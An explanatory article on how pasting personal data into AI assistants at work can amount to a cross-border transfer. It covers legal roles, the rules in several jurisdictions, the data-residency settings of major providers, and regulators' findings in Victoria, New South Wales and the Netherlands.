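# Cross-border transfers of personal data through everyday use of AI tools

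## Why an ordinary prompt can send personal data abroad

A cross-border transfer of personal data takes place when an organisation sends information about identifiable people to a recipient in another jurisdiction, or lets a recipient there see it. Many data protection laws set conditions for such transfers. The familiar ones are planned, such as when a subsidiary keeps its staff records in a database at its foreign parent company. With AI assistants, a transfer can happen without any planning. When someone pastes a long document into a chat window to get a summary, the text, including any information about other people, goes to a company that is often in another country.

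### A grievance file from three offices

Suppose a company has offices in Montreal, Madrid and Mexico City, and employees in all three have filed grievances. A manager has gathered them into one file, which contains names, job titles, interview notes, a doctor's letter about one complainant's sick leave, and accusations against colleagues who have not yet responded. She has to brief the directors the next morning, so she pastes the whole file into a US provider's AI assistant and asks for a two-page summary.

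In *Data protection issues for employers to consider when using generative AI*, Zoe Argento imagines a head of human resources who uploads pay data on a global workforce to a generative AI tool because the chief executive wants slides at short notice. Lawyers who advise employers worry about very similar cases. Argento adds that staff data is the most sensitive data most companies hold.

The manager's prompt includes more than the sentence she typed. A prompt is everything sent to the model with a request: the instruction, the attached file, the earlier messages in the conversation and any text that software adds. A follow-up question therefore sends the grievances to the model again. Many workplace tools also search a store of company documents and add whatever matches the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report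 published by the European Data Protection Board (the joint body of the EU's national regulators), warns that such a search may pull in personal information. The prompt can then contain a colleague's appraisal that the manager never opened.

Deleting the names would not help much either. Quebec's statute for businesses, the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (Légis Québec, 1993), defines personal information as any information that relates to a person and allows that person to be identified "directly or indirectly". For example, every colleague would know who "the head of payroll in Madrid" is. Argento notes that removing names and identification numbers does not necessarily exempt data from EU and Californian law, either.

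### Who the parties are

Five parties are involved: the manager, her employer, the AI provider, the cloud host whose machines the provider may rent, and the people described in the file. Their legal roles depend on what each actually does with the data.

The employer is normally the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here, it collected the grievances and wants them summarised, and the manager has no separate role. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023), which explain when EU transfer rules apply, give the example of George, who works for a Polish company and opens its databases from a laptop abroad. George is "an integral part of the controller", so the data has not gone to anyone else. If he passed it to another company there, his employer would be making a transfer. In the same way, when the manager pastes the file into an AI tool, the company discloses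 it.

A company may be treated as disclosing personal data even when an employee breaks its rules by putting the data into an AI tool. *GenAI tools in the workplace*, published by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes a fictional case that the regulator adapted from a real breach notification. An employee of a car insurer uploads a customer's financial hardship application to ChatGPT. According to Bright Law's *GenAI and privacy case study*, the employee broke company policy, but the case still treats the insurer as the party that disclosed the customer's information.

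The provider's role is harder to determine. It is a processor as long as it handles the file only on the company's instructions, to produce the summary. If it also keeps prompts to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that part, because it is then pursuing its own purpose. According to the EDPB expert report, it is doubtful that a provider that owns the model can easily remain a mere processor, and joint controllership may often fit better. Ownership alone seems a weak reason for this, because a provider that produces the summary and then deletes the file has not used it for its own purposes. The cloud host is usually a sub-processor, a company that does part of the processor's work.

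The exporter sends the data and the importer receives it. If the company sends the file straight to the US provider, the company is the exporter and the provider is the importer. A processor can also be an exporter. If the company contracts with the provider's French subsidiary, which passes prompts to a host in the United States, the subsidiary is the exporter under the EDPB guidelines. It acts on the company's behalf, and the company remains responsible as well. Companies in the same group can also be exporter and importer to each other. If the three offices are separate legal entities and the manager sits in Montreal, the Madrid grievances may already have been transferred before she opened the assistant.

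The people whose data is in the file play no part in the transfer. They have rights over the data, but nobody has told them where it went, so they have little reason to use those rights.

### What "inadvertent" means

The manager deliberately pasted the file into the assistant to get a summary. Doing so also sent a copy of the grievances to a foreign company. That transfer was inadvertent because it was a side effect of her request.

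People working through a long document do not always notice that it contains personal data. They may think of the assistant as a program on their computer, like a spell-checker, and forget that another company receives the text. Or they may know all this but not which country that company is in, which is hard to find out even for someone who cares. López-González (2021), in *Trade and cross-border data flows*, a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), points out that what looks like a domestic transfer sometimes crosses a border. An earlier OECD paper, also titled *Trade and cross-border data flows* (2018), gives the example of a computer in Paris that queried a server in the United States when it opened the OECD's own online library.

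Mondaq's *The use of generative artificial intelligence in the workplace* reports guidance from the Turkish data protection authority on "shadow AI", meaning staff use of AI tools without the employer's knowledge or approval. Shadow AI typically starts with employees who want to work faster or get through routine tasks.

The transfer rules apply to a prompt even if the person who wrote it meant well. The EU's test depends on who sends the data, who receives it and where the recipient is. Quebec's statute requires a business to make an assessment before it communicates personal information outside the province. People can follow rules like these only if they know the data is about to leave. In the manager's case nobody knew, so nobody looked for a legal ground or made an assessment.

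### Transfer, breach and training use

People who worry about AI tools often confuse transfers, breaches and training use, but any of these can happen without the others. A transfer depends on who receives the data and in which jurisdiction. A breach depends on whether the people who disclosed, saw or used the data were allowed to. Training use depends on what the provider does with the data afterwards.

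Quebec's statute defines a breach, which it calls a "confidentiality incident", as any access to personal information, or use or communication of it, that the law does not authorise, as well as the loss of such information or any other breach of its protection. This can happen when an intruder copies the provider's records, or when a user pastes personal information into an AI tool. In 2024 the Dutch regulator warned companies after several leaks through chatbots, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024). In one case, a family doctor's assistant had entered patients' private information into a program that used ChatGPT. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* notes that a breach often obliges the organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected, and that employers do not always realise one has occurred.

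Whether a provider trains on users' data depends heavily on the type of account. According to IPC NSW's *Privacy risks associated with the use of generative AI tools* (2026), guidance from the privacy regulator of New South Wales, providers often train on data from individual accounts, especially free ones, unless the user opts out. For enterprise services, training is often off by default. In a hypothetical case from the guide, an employee uploads real reports about people's mental health from a private account, the provider trains on them, and months later the model reproduces the details for a researcher. This harm does not depend on data crossing a border, since it could also happen with a provider in Sydney.

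The Madrid part of the grievance file shows how the three come apart.

| What happens | Transfer? | Breach? | Training use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager uses a US assistant that the company has approved, with a contract and a legal ground in place and training switched off | Yes | No | No |
| She uses a private account with a US provider, against company policy, with training on | Yes | Probably | Yes |
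| She uses a private account with a Spanish provider that keeps everything in Spain, with training on | No | Probably | Yes |
| She uses an approved Spanish assistant, and a thief in Spain copies its records | No | Yes | No |

Even careful companies can overlook that switching off training, though sensible, does not stop the transfer. An exporter must satisfy the transfer rules before sending the data, whereas the duty to notify arises only after a breach.

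### Why states restrict transfers

Transfer rules exist mainly because personal data often loses legal protection when it crosses a border. Inside the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, protects a complainant in Madrid, and a regulator can enforce it against her employer. The EDPB guidelines describe several ways this protection can weaken once a company outside the EU holds her complaint. The company may not be subject to the GDPR. Even if it is, local law may conflict with the GDPR or give local authorities disproportionate access to the data. European regulators and courts may also find it hard to enforce the law against a company outside their territory. Without transfer rules, an employer could avoid much of its own country's law by choosing a supplier abroad.

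Governments also have other motives, not all of which concern the people in the data. López-González lists national security, data security, regulators' access to records for audits, and keeping data at home as a resource for domestic industry. That last motive would be a reason to object to a US assistant even if it protected privacy perfectly.

Restricting data flows also has economic costs. The OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* estimates that global GDP would fall by 4.5% if every economy fully restricted its data flows. Removing all the rules would lower GDP by nearly 1%, because the loss of trust would outweigh the savings in trade costs. If every economy adopted an open regime with safeguards, GDP would rise by 1.77%. These figures come from economic models and cover far more than personal data, so they offer reasonable support for having some safeguards but don't show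 how a company should handle a grievance file.

### Four approaches to regulation

The OECD papers rank countries' rules by how strictly they limit transfers, from no rules to case-by-case official approval. Someone about to paste a file into an AI tool will find it more useful to sort the rules by what must happen before the data can go abroad. The approaches overlap, and one country may use different ones for different kinds of data.

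EU law prohibits transferring personal data outside the EU unless a legal ground allows it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* sets out the order in which an exporter should look for one. The first is an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that the destination protects personal data well enough, which allows data to travel as if it had stayed within the EU. Without one, the exporter needs safeguards, most often standard contractual clauses. These are model terms that the people whose data is transferred can enforce directly against both exporter and importer. After these come exceptions for specific situations. According to Argento, most data protection laws work in broadly this way, prohibiting transfers except on a limited list of grounds, though the lists differ from country to country.

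Before sending personal information outside Quebec, a business must weigh how sensitive the information is, what it is for, what measures would protect it and what law applies at the destination. It may send the information only if it concludes that the protection would be adequate, and it needs a written agreement that reflects the assessment. The same rules apply when it hires a service provider outside Quebec, as it usually does when it uses an AI assistant. A provider elsewhere in Canada, such as in Toronto, counts as outside. Quebec leaves more of the judgement to the business than the EU does, although an EU exporter that relies on contractual clauses must also assess whether they will work at the destination.

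**Accountability of the sender, with notice or consent.** Under this approach, data can leave the country without prior approval, but the sender is responsible for what happens to it. In the purest version, which López-González describes, firms may send data freely but are liable if something goes wrong. OECD slides for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum give the US Privacy Act as an example and place Australia's privacy principles close to it, because under those principles the data holder judges whether the transfer is safe. Some laws add consent as an alternative. A public agency in New South Wales may disclose personal information outside the state if it reasonably believes the recipient is under substantially similar obligations, or if the person expressly agrees. To rely on consent, the manager would have to ask everyone in the file, including the people accused in it.

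**Bans on named destinations.** Under these bans, the destination alone rules out a transfer, whatever contract or assessment is in place. In early 2025 the Dutch government forbade civil servants to use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, after the Dutch data protection authority had warned that personal data uploaded to it could be sent to China. The OECD's *Netherlands bans DeepSeek AI chatbot for public officials* (2025) lists similar bans in Taiwan, Italy and Australia, amid concerns about espionage and privacy. Such bans are easy to understand and quick to apply, but they can be narrow. The Dutch ban applies only to public officials, so a private firm in Amsterdam still has to work through the ordinary EU rules before its staff paste anything into DeepSeek.

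## Where a prompt goes after it is sent

To follow any of these rules, a company has to know where a prompt goes, and one prompt often goes to several places. Software puts the text together, a gateway picks a data centre, and a model there writes the summary. Filters may scan the text for misuse, a database keeps the conversation, and the provider's staff or other companies may later see parts of it. The country can change at almost any of these steps, and may depend on a setting, a price, how busy the servers are or where an engineer works.

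### From the chat window to the model

Suppose the manager's company has bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organisations, and has chosen Europe as its region. When she presses Enter, the app puts together a prompt that includes the file and the earlier messages. It may also add memories, which are notes that ChatGPT keeps from past conversations. If she asked for advice about one of the complainants last month, some of that conversation can end up in today's prompt.

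By the time all the grievances are in the prompt, some of the text may already be abroad. Ordinary software has to extract the text from a PDF or Word file before a model can work on it. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, a help page for business customers, this extraction may take place outside the chosen region, even if the model runs inside it. The doctor's letter could therefore pass through a server in another country before the model processes it. OpenAI automatically deletes the temporary copies this creates once it no longer needs them, but it gives no time limit.

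A gateway, the software that receives requests and passes them on, then chooses a data centre. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists the options on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running models made by various companies. A developer can keep requests in a single region, let them move within a geography such as the EU, or let them go to any supported region in the world. For a request sent from Sydney, the prefix "au" in the developer's code keeps it in Australian regions, while "apac" lets it go anywhere in Asia-Pacific that Bedrock supports. People who use the developer's app are unlikely to know which prefix it contains.

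Keeping data in one place can also cost more. For some models, AWS charges less for worldwide routing than for routing within a geography. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a similar arrangement for the Claude API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude models. By default, the model may run in any available part of the world. A customer can restrict it to the United States, which costs 10% more on recent models. Each reply includes a field showing where the model ran, so a company can record where its data went, but only after the data has been sent there.

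Inference then takes place on GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models. Microsoft encrypts data in transit and at rest wherever its Copilot assistant runs a model, which protects the file from someone who taps a cable or steals a disk. But the model has to work on readable text, so this encryption does not keep the grievances out of the country where the GPUs are.

Providers also scan conversations for misuse. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's policy allowed it to train on conversations its safety team had flagged, regardless of users' choices about training. The policy did not apply where Anthropic acted as a processor for a business, so a manager using a private account would have had less protection. A file full of quoted threats or harassment could plausibly set off a filter.

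### What remains, and who else sees it

After the model answers, OpenAI stores the conversation, the uploaded file and any backups in the region that the customer chose. Billing information, login records and the workspace name may be stored elsewhere. These records contain little information about the complainants, but they can identify the manager.

Deleting a conversation does not always remove it. In 2025, a preservation order in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI made the company keep chats that users had deleted. The order has since ended, but it shows that a court in a provider's own country can override the provider's normal retention period.

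People may also read stored conversations. Tao and colleagues found that Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps treats the human reviewers who read and annotate conversations as third parties. Google warns users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". This warning comes too late to help the people in the manager's file, who never had the chance to read it.

The location of staff matters as well as the location of servers. If a support engineer outside Europe opens the grievance file to investigate a fault, the engineer sees the data in that other country, even if the only stored copy stays in Europe. An unofficial copy of Microsoft documentation describes one way to limit this, in which staff use a virtual desktop that appears on their own screen but runs on a machine inside the EU. They can view pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace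 people's identifiers, but no data remains outside the EU afterwards. This makes copying harder, though staff abroad can still see the data.

Web search sends data out by another route. If the manager asks whether an accusation in the file has appeared in the press, the assistant may turn her question into a search query that contains a name and an employer. The query is far shorter than the grievance file but may contain its most sensitive information. OpenAI treats data sent to a web browsing provider or connected app as subject to that company's own terms on storage, processing and location. Anthropic warns business customers that connected services such as Slack and Google Drive process data on their own infrastructure, regardless of where Claude runs. AI agents can send data to outside services many times during one task.

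A provider based in Europe may still share prompts with companies elsewhere. Tao and colleagues report that the French company Mistral added two recipients of users' input in a December 2024 version of its privacy policy. One was Black Forest Labs, which generates images and also received the model's output. The other was Brave, a US company that supplied web search. A person who chose Mistral because it was French could therefore have sent part of a prompt to a US company.

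### Storage in a region and inference in a region

Providers use "data residency" for two commitments. Storage residency fixes where they keep saved conversations and files, and inference residency fixes where the model processes them. Storage residency does not guarantee inference residency, because running a model requires a temporary copy of the prompt, which can go to another country even if the saved copy does not.

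OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, including Canada, but inference residency only in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The Montreal office could therefore keep its grievance file on a disk in Canada while a model in another country summarised it. Each follow-up question could send the text abroad again. An administrator who checked only the storage setting might reasonably conclude that the data never left Canada.

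European customers were in a similar position for almost a year. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced European storage in February 2025. The company added the option of running models on European GPUs for ChatGPT's business, education and healthcare customers in January 2026. Until then, "data residency in Europe" accurately described where OpenAI stored their conversations, but it did not commit OpenAI to running the model there.

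Even OpenAI's inference residency commitment covers only the work done on GPUs, so text extraction, routing, authentication and analytics may still take place elsewhere. The setting applies only to new conversations. If a company turns it on halfway through a project, the manager would have to start a new chat and paste the file again for it to take effect.

Anthropic also has separate settings for storage and inference, but its options differ. On its own API, data can be stored only in the United States, while inference can run either worldwide or only in the United States. A Spanish company that uses this API therefore cannot keep storage or inference within the EU. By default, even a US company's prompts may be processed abroad.

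The same model can run in different locations depending on which company a customer buys it from. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* directs customers with regional requirements to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *EU-Region für Claude* (Cornelißen, 2026), from the German trade press, also points to AWS as the way to get a European region. Cornelißen adds that German tax law's record-keeping rules are a stronger reason to want one than the GDPR is.

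Choosing a European region in a cloud service has not always been enough, however. In April 2026 a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum about Claude in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers. The moderator Karnam Venkata Rajeswari (2026) replied that Anthropic managed the infrastructure that ran those models, and that processing did not yet take place entirely in data centres operated by Microsoft, even if a customer selected a region in Sweden or Germany. The reply described a transitional arrangement, so it is weak evidence about the service now, but it shows why customers should ask which company runs the model as well as which region they have selected.

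### Overflow and exclusions

Demand for AI varies over the day, and a provider short of GPUs in one region may use GPUs in another. Microsoft's version of this, flex routing, applies to the EU Data Boundary, the company's commitment to store and process business customers' data within the EU and the neighbouring countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). With flex routing on, Copilot may run a model in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. Saved data stays inside the boundary, apart from limited pseudonymised data that Microsoft may store elsewhere for security and operations.

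According to itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, Microsoft introduced flex routing on 17 April 2026 and turned it on by default. An administrator can turn it off, which keeps inference inside the boundary even at busy times. Otherwise, the same request might stay in the EU when demand is low but go to Australia when demand is high, so a company that tested the service at a quiet time could draw the wrong conclusion about where its data goes.

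Microsoft also sells processing within a single country, with a similar exception. It commits to process Copilot interactions inside the country's borders "under normal operations", so a buyer who needs a strict guarantee would have to find out which conditions fall outside normal operations.

Models from other companies can fall outside a commitment that covers the rest of a product. In January 2026 Anthropic became a sub-processor for Microsoft, so Copilot could use Claude under Microsoft's own contract terms. But Microsoft excluded Claude from the EU Data Boundary and left it off by default in the EU, EFTA countries and the UK.

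A separate setting controlled Claude inside Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft turned it on by default for customers in the same countries whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026. An employee of a new customer in Madrid could ask Copilot to tidy a spreadsheet of complaints and send its contents outside the boundary, even though no one there had turned the setting on. An administrator who checked only the general Claude setting, which was off, could have missed this.

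In early November, Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude's processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. Microsoft will also turn Claude on by default for these customers on 9 December 2026 unless an administrator has disabled it, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same date for the UK, which is outside the EU Data Boundary.

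Some of the most advanced Claude models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, remain an exception. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted by Topedia Blog, Anthropic itself must store data from these models, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover that data. The models are off by default, but an administrator who turns them on to get better summaries also changes who stores the grievance file and on what terms.

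New features can have the same effect as new models. OpenAI extends residency only to features it lists as supported, and it disables unsupported features for customers with residency. For example, customers with inference residency in the United Arab Emirates cannot search OpenAI's internal index of the web, but they can still use external web search, which sends queries to another company, unless an administrator blocks it.

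### Business terms in late 2026

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft offer business customers the following terms. The details of Microsoft's flex routing date from June. "Europe" in OpenAI's terms means the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

| Service | Where the provider stores content | Where the model runs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, bought from OpenAI | The customer's choice of ten regions | In Europe, the US or the UAE, for eligible customers with inference residency there | Text extraction, routing, web search and connected apps |
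| ChatGPT Enterprise, bought through AWS Marketplace | The same ten regions | In the US, for customers with inference residency; no such commitment elsewhere | As above |
| Claude API, bought from Anthropic | United States | Worldwide by default, or only in the US at extra cost | Older models do not support the US-only setting |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, for EU customers | EU and EFTA | EU and EFTA; also the US, Canada or Australia at peak times if flex routing is on | Limited pseudonymised data |
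| Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for EU customers | EU and EFTA | Outside the EU Data Boundary until the move planned for the end of 2026 | Anthropic stores data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Where a prompt is processed can depend on how a company buys the service. A European customer that buys ChatGPT Enterprise from OpenAI can get both storage and inference in Europe. If it buys the same product through AWS Marketplace, it can get European storage but not European inference. A purchasing department could make that choice without knowing that it affects where personal data is processed.

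People with personal accounts usually have less control. OpenAI offers a choice of storage region only to Enterprise and Edu customers and to eligible users of its API. Even if the manager's employer has bought European data residency, the employer's settings do not apply when she pastes the file into her own ChatGPT account.

### What privacy policies disclose

For people with private accounts, a provider's privacy policy is often the main source of information about where their data goes. Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of these policies and 115 related documents, published up to August 2025 by 11 providers in the United States, France, China, Canada and Israel. They found old versions through the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and used software to match sentences in each version with the most similar ones in the next. They identified 3,463 changes this way and sorted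 them by topic.

The study also compared the topics covered in nine companies' latest policies, leaving out Google and Meta because their main policies cover too many other products. Eight of the nine policies described transfers to other countries or recipients. The exception was xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. It had moved its section on European privacy rights into a separate document earlier in 2025, which may explain the omission.

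OpenAI and Anthropic named the legal basis for their transfers, citing the GDPR's articles on adequacy decisions and on safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. Mistral promised to ensure that its service providers had adequate safeguards when they processed data outside the EU. Anthropic added a section for Brazil, where it relied on contractual clauses approved by the Brazilian regulator.

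The policies gave less information about who received the data. Only four of the nine identified the third parties involved: those of xAI, DeepSeek, the Canadian company Cohere and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Mistral had moved its list of service providers to a separate website. DeepSeek's policy covered both transfers and recipients, yet several governments have banned officials from using its chatbot, so a complete policy is not a reliable sign of safety.

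Retention periods were also hard to determine. Seven policies described how long the company kept data, but only Mistral's tied the period to particular types of information. Users could rarely learn from these policies when a provider would delete an uploaded medical letter, as opposed to an email address.

Several companies had also made their wording less specific over time. OpenAI replaced references to California's privacy statute with "local law", and Mistral grouped the GDPR and the Californian statute under "Applicable Data Protection Law". Broader wording means a company doesn't have to rewrite its policy whenever a law changes, but it makes it harder for users to work out which rules the company thinks it must follow.

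The policies are hard to read in any case. Across all versions, they averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average for general software in 2019. This comparison is imperfect because policies for other software may also have grown longer since then. In 2025, the median policy required nearly 16 years of schooling on a standard readability scale, and about three-quarters of sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes".

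Companies changed their policies most visibly when they launched products, while their responses to regulators tended to come later. For example, xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train Grok. Tao and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations, since a company may have had several reasons for a change.

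A policy may also not cover the tool someone is using. DeepSeek's does not cover apps that other developers build on its platform, and Anthropic's does not cover apps that use Claude in the background when Anthropic is only a processor. If the manager had pasted her file into a meeting-notes app built on one of these models, she would have had to check the app maker's policy first to find out which AI company received the file, and the app maker might not have named it.

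## What people put into AI tools, and the workplace incidents regulators have examined

How much personal data crosses borders this way depends on what people put into their prompts, which providers can see but outsiders rarely can. The best evidence comes from chats that users agreed to share with researchers and from investigations opened after workplace incidents.

### Personal data in real conversations

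*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examines WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced with newer models. WildChat's creators gave people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to share their data. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and their colleagues work at universities and research institutes, not for a company that sells chatbots or security software.

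The researchers drew 5,000 English conversations at random, taking only one from each internet address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They used GPT-4 to sort the conversations by task, such as translation or code editing, and a commercial Microsoft tool to search them for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. They then checked samples by hand and dropped the categories with too many errors.

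The Microsoft tool found at least one such detail in more than 70% of queries, most often the name of a person or an organisation. It also found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, tasks where the researchers had not expected many. Someone who wants a letter translated is probably not thinking about the people it mentions.

The share of conversations that contained personal data about a real person was probably lower than 70%, however. An organisation's name is not personal data by itself, and people's names appeared most often in stories and role-play, where many may have been fictional. The tool also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were account numbers, and most were access tokens, which programs use like passwords.

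However, the tool missed a lot. WildChat had already been filtered for personal details once, with software that often missed untidily formatted ones. Many revealing facts, such as drug use or sexual preferences, are also not identifiers. Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic of this kind, and about 4% of conversations concerned health. Redaction software that relies on a similar detector would miss much of this.

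Some users shared information about other people. They pasted private emails and text messages word for word, especially about work and money. One user asked for help with a message reporting that a named person had "agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00". An associate professor who wanted a recommendation letter for a student supplied the student's courses and marks. The professor had agreed to share the conversation with researchers, but there is no reason to think the student had.

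WildChat is weak evidence of how people use AI tools at work. The researchers warn that people may have chosen a free research chatbot for requests they would not make elsewhere. They found a similar mix of personal details in 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to make public, but people who publish their chats are not typical either. Neither collection shows how often employees paste in a customer list or a personnel file.

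### What employers can see

OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) includes a count of AI use at work based on computer logs rather than a questionnaire. OVIC, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, regulates privacy in the public sector of the Australian state of Victoria. The state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing found that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website on a departmental device between July and December 2023. This figure is more trustworthy than a vendor's survey because the department had no AI or security product to sell.

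The logs counted only visits and did not record what anyone typed. Some of the nearly 900 employees may have been curious and typed nothing about their work, while others may have used their own phones, which the logs did not cover. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed these employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. Only ten replied, mentioning tasks such as translation, document writing and creating an Outlook macro.

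Senior staff at the department reviewed 796 child protection cases that one work unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The documents included court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The signs included American spelling, unusually polished language and overly positive descriptions of families. These clues are imperfect, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a strange passage came from ChatGPT or from poor work by a person. Even so, the contrast with the ten replies suggests that surveys can miss the most sensitive uses, because employees have good reason not to mention them.

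Even when an employer suspects a particular person, it may not be able to find out what they put into an AI tool. Axel Spies, a lawyer at Potomac Law, notes that if an employee used a private account, the employer may have no legal right to see the conversations. It then has to work out what left the organisation from what the employee admits and any traces in the finished work.

### A court report in Victoria

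The department had searched its logs and files because of a single court report. In or around September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The court uses such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and what kind. The worker's manager signed off on the report.

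About a week after the department submitted the report, one of its lawyers read it on the day of another hearing and noticed odd language and a weak risk assessment. The report described the father using a child's doll for sexual purposes, but elsewhere listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents cared for the child. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. The faulty report did not change what happened to the child.

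The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, claiming to have removed names first. Neither the department nor OVIC could see the conversation, but OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other details about the child, the parents and a carer. The passages that read like ChatGPT's were full of names, and a worker who wanted to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and put them back afterwards. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had entered clients' names when showing them how to use the tool. This evidence is circumstantial but fairly persuasive. The department accepted that it had broken the privacy rules, but maintained that nobody could confirm what the worker had typed.

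OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of Victoria's Information Privacy Principles. These two principles require the state's public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. The department pointed to its technology policy, its online privacy training and some sessions for managers that had covered the risks of AI. OVIC answered that ordinary staff could not have learned from these how to handle a new tool like ChatGPT. The department issued AI guidance to all staff in late October 2023, after the worker had used ChatGPT for the report.

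In September 2024 OVIC concluded that guidance alone was not enough for child protection. It ordered the department to forbid child protection staff to use such AI tools and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from November 2024 until 5 November 2026. The department also had to block Microsoft 365 Copilot, watch for similar new tools and report to OVIC four times on how well the measures worked. Failing to comply with the order is a criminal offence.

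The foreign destination had little effect on this outcome. OVIC described OpenAI as "an overseas company" when it announced the findings, but the security breach did not depend on that, because sending the information to a company in Melbourne would also have put it beyond the department's control. The ban also made no exception for chatbots that process data in Victoria.

Victoria's Information Privacy Principle 9 covers sending personal information outside the state. In a footnote, OVIC listed it among several principles that the worker's use of ChatGPT may have breached, but did not decide the point. OVIC had been much more definite earlier in 2024, in its *Public Statement* on ChatGPT. It considered a hypothetical manager who enters five job candidates' CVs, interview notes and references to get a recommendation, and said that storing this content outside Victoria contravenes Principle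 9.

That example closely resembles the manager's grievance file, so a public body in Victoria has good reason to take the transfer rule seriously. OVIC did not explain why it left the rule out of its findings in the real case. A further finding would probably have added little, since blocking the tools would stop both the transfers and the unauthorised disclosures. In the public statement, OVIC told organisations to treat the entry of personal information into ChatGPT as a security incident and to notify it immediately.

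### A spreadsheet of flood victims in New South Wales

After the 2022 floods, the government of New South Wales offered to buy flood-prone homes in the north of the state or help pay to rebuild or raise them. Applicants had to give the agency in charge a good deal of personal information. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, a temporary employee uploaded a spreadsheet about applicants to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. The spreadsheet had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows.

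The public learned of this almost seven months later, on a public holiday in October. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave the first estimate, which was up to 3,000 people affected. Forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031. The spreadsheet contained names, contact details, dates of birth, sensitive health information and some comments about people's finances, but no passport, driver's licence or tax file numbers. The agency does not explain in its account how it discovered the upload.

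In her statement *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025), the state's recovery minister, Janelle Saffin, announced an expert review, which found weaknesses in the agency's governance, training and data security. The agency then limited manual downloads from its grants system, added controls to stop staff uploading personal information to AI tools, and expanded its privacy training. It notified the state's Privacy Commissioner, as the law required, but the commissioner does not appear to have published a ruling.

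The NSW Reconstruction Authority told applicants it had no evidence that anyone had put the data online or that a third party had accessed it. Investigators also monitored the dark web, where criminals often trade stolen data. These checks help guard against fraud, but OpenAI is itself a third party and had received the whole spreadsheet. The agency called ChatGPT an unauthorised third-party platform but did not mention which country the data had gone to. New South Wales sets conditions on public agencies that disclose personal information outside the state, so the upload raised questions about cross-border transfer as well as security.

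### Breach reports in the Netherlands

In its August 2024 warning, *Caution*, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said that several organisations had reported data breaches in which employees shared personal data of patients or customers with a chatbot. Besides the leak from a family doctor's practice, the authority described a telecoms employee who had entered a file containing customers' addresses, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable.

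The authority counts unauthorised or unintended access to personal data as a breach. A breach therefore occurs when the chatbot company gains access to the file, even if nobody outside that company sees it. The authority was especially critical of sharing medical data with a technology company, because the law gives such data extra protection. It objected to who received the data, so the same objection would apply to a chatbot company in Amsterdam.

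The authority does consider where data goes in other cases. Its warning about DeepSeek, for example, concerned data going to China. The 2024 warning may differ because it followed reports from organisations whose staff had often used chatbots on their own initiative and against their employers' rules. The breach in those cases was clear without asking where the servers were.

*AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) describes a later Dutch case in which the municipality of Eindhoven reported a data leak after employees uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools. Westhoeve, who writes for the law firm Ploum, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience and says their scope and impact are unclear.

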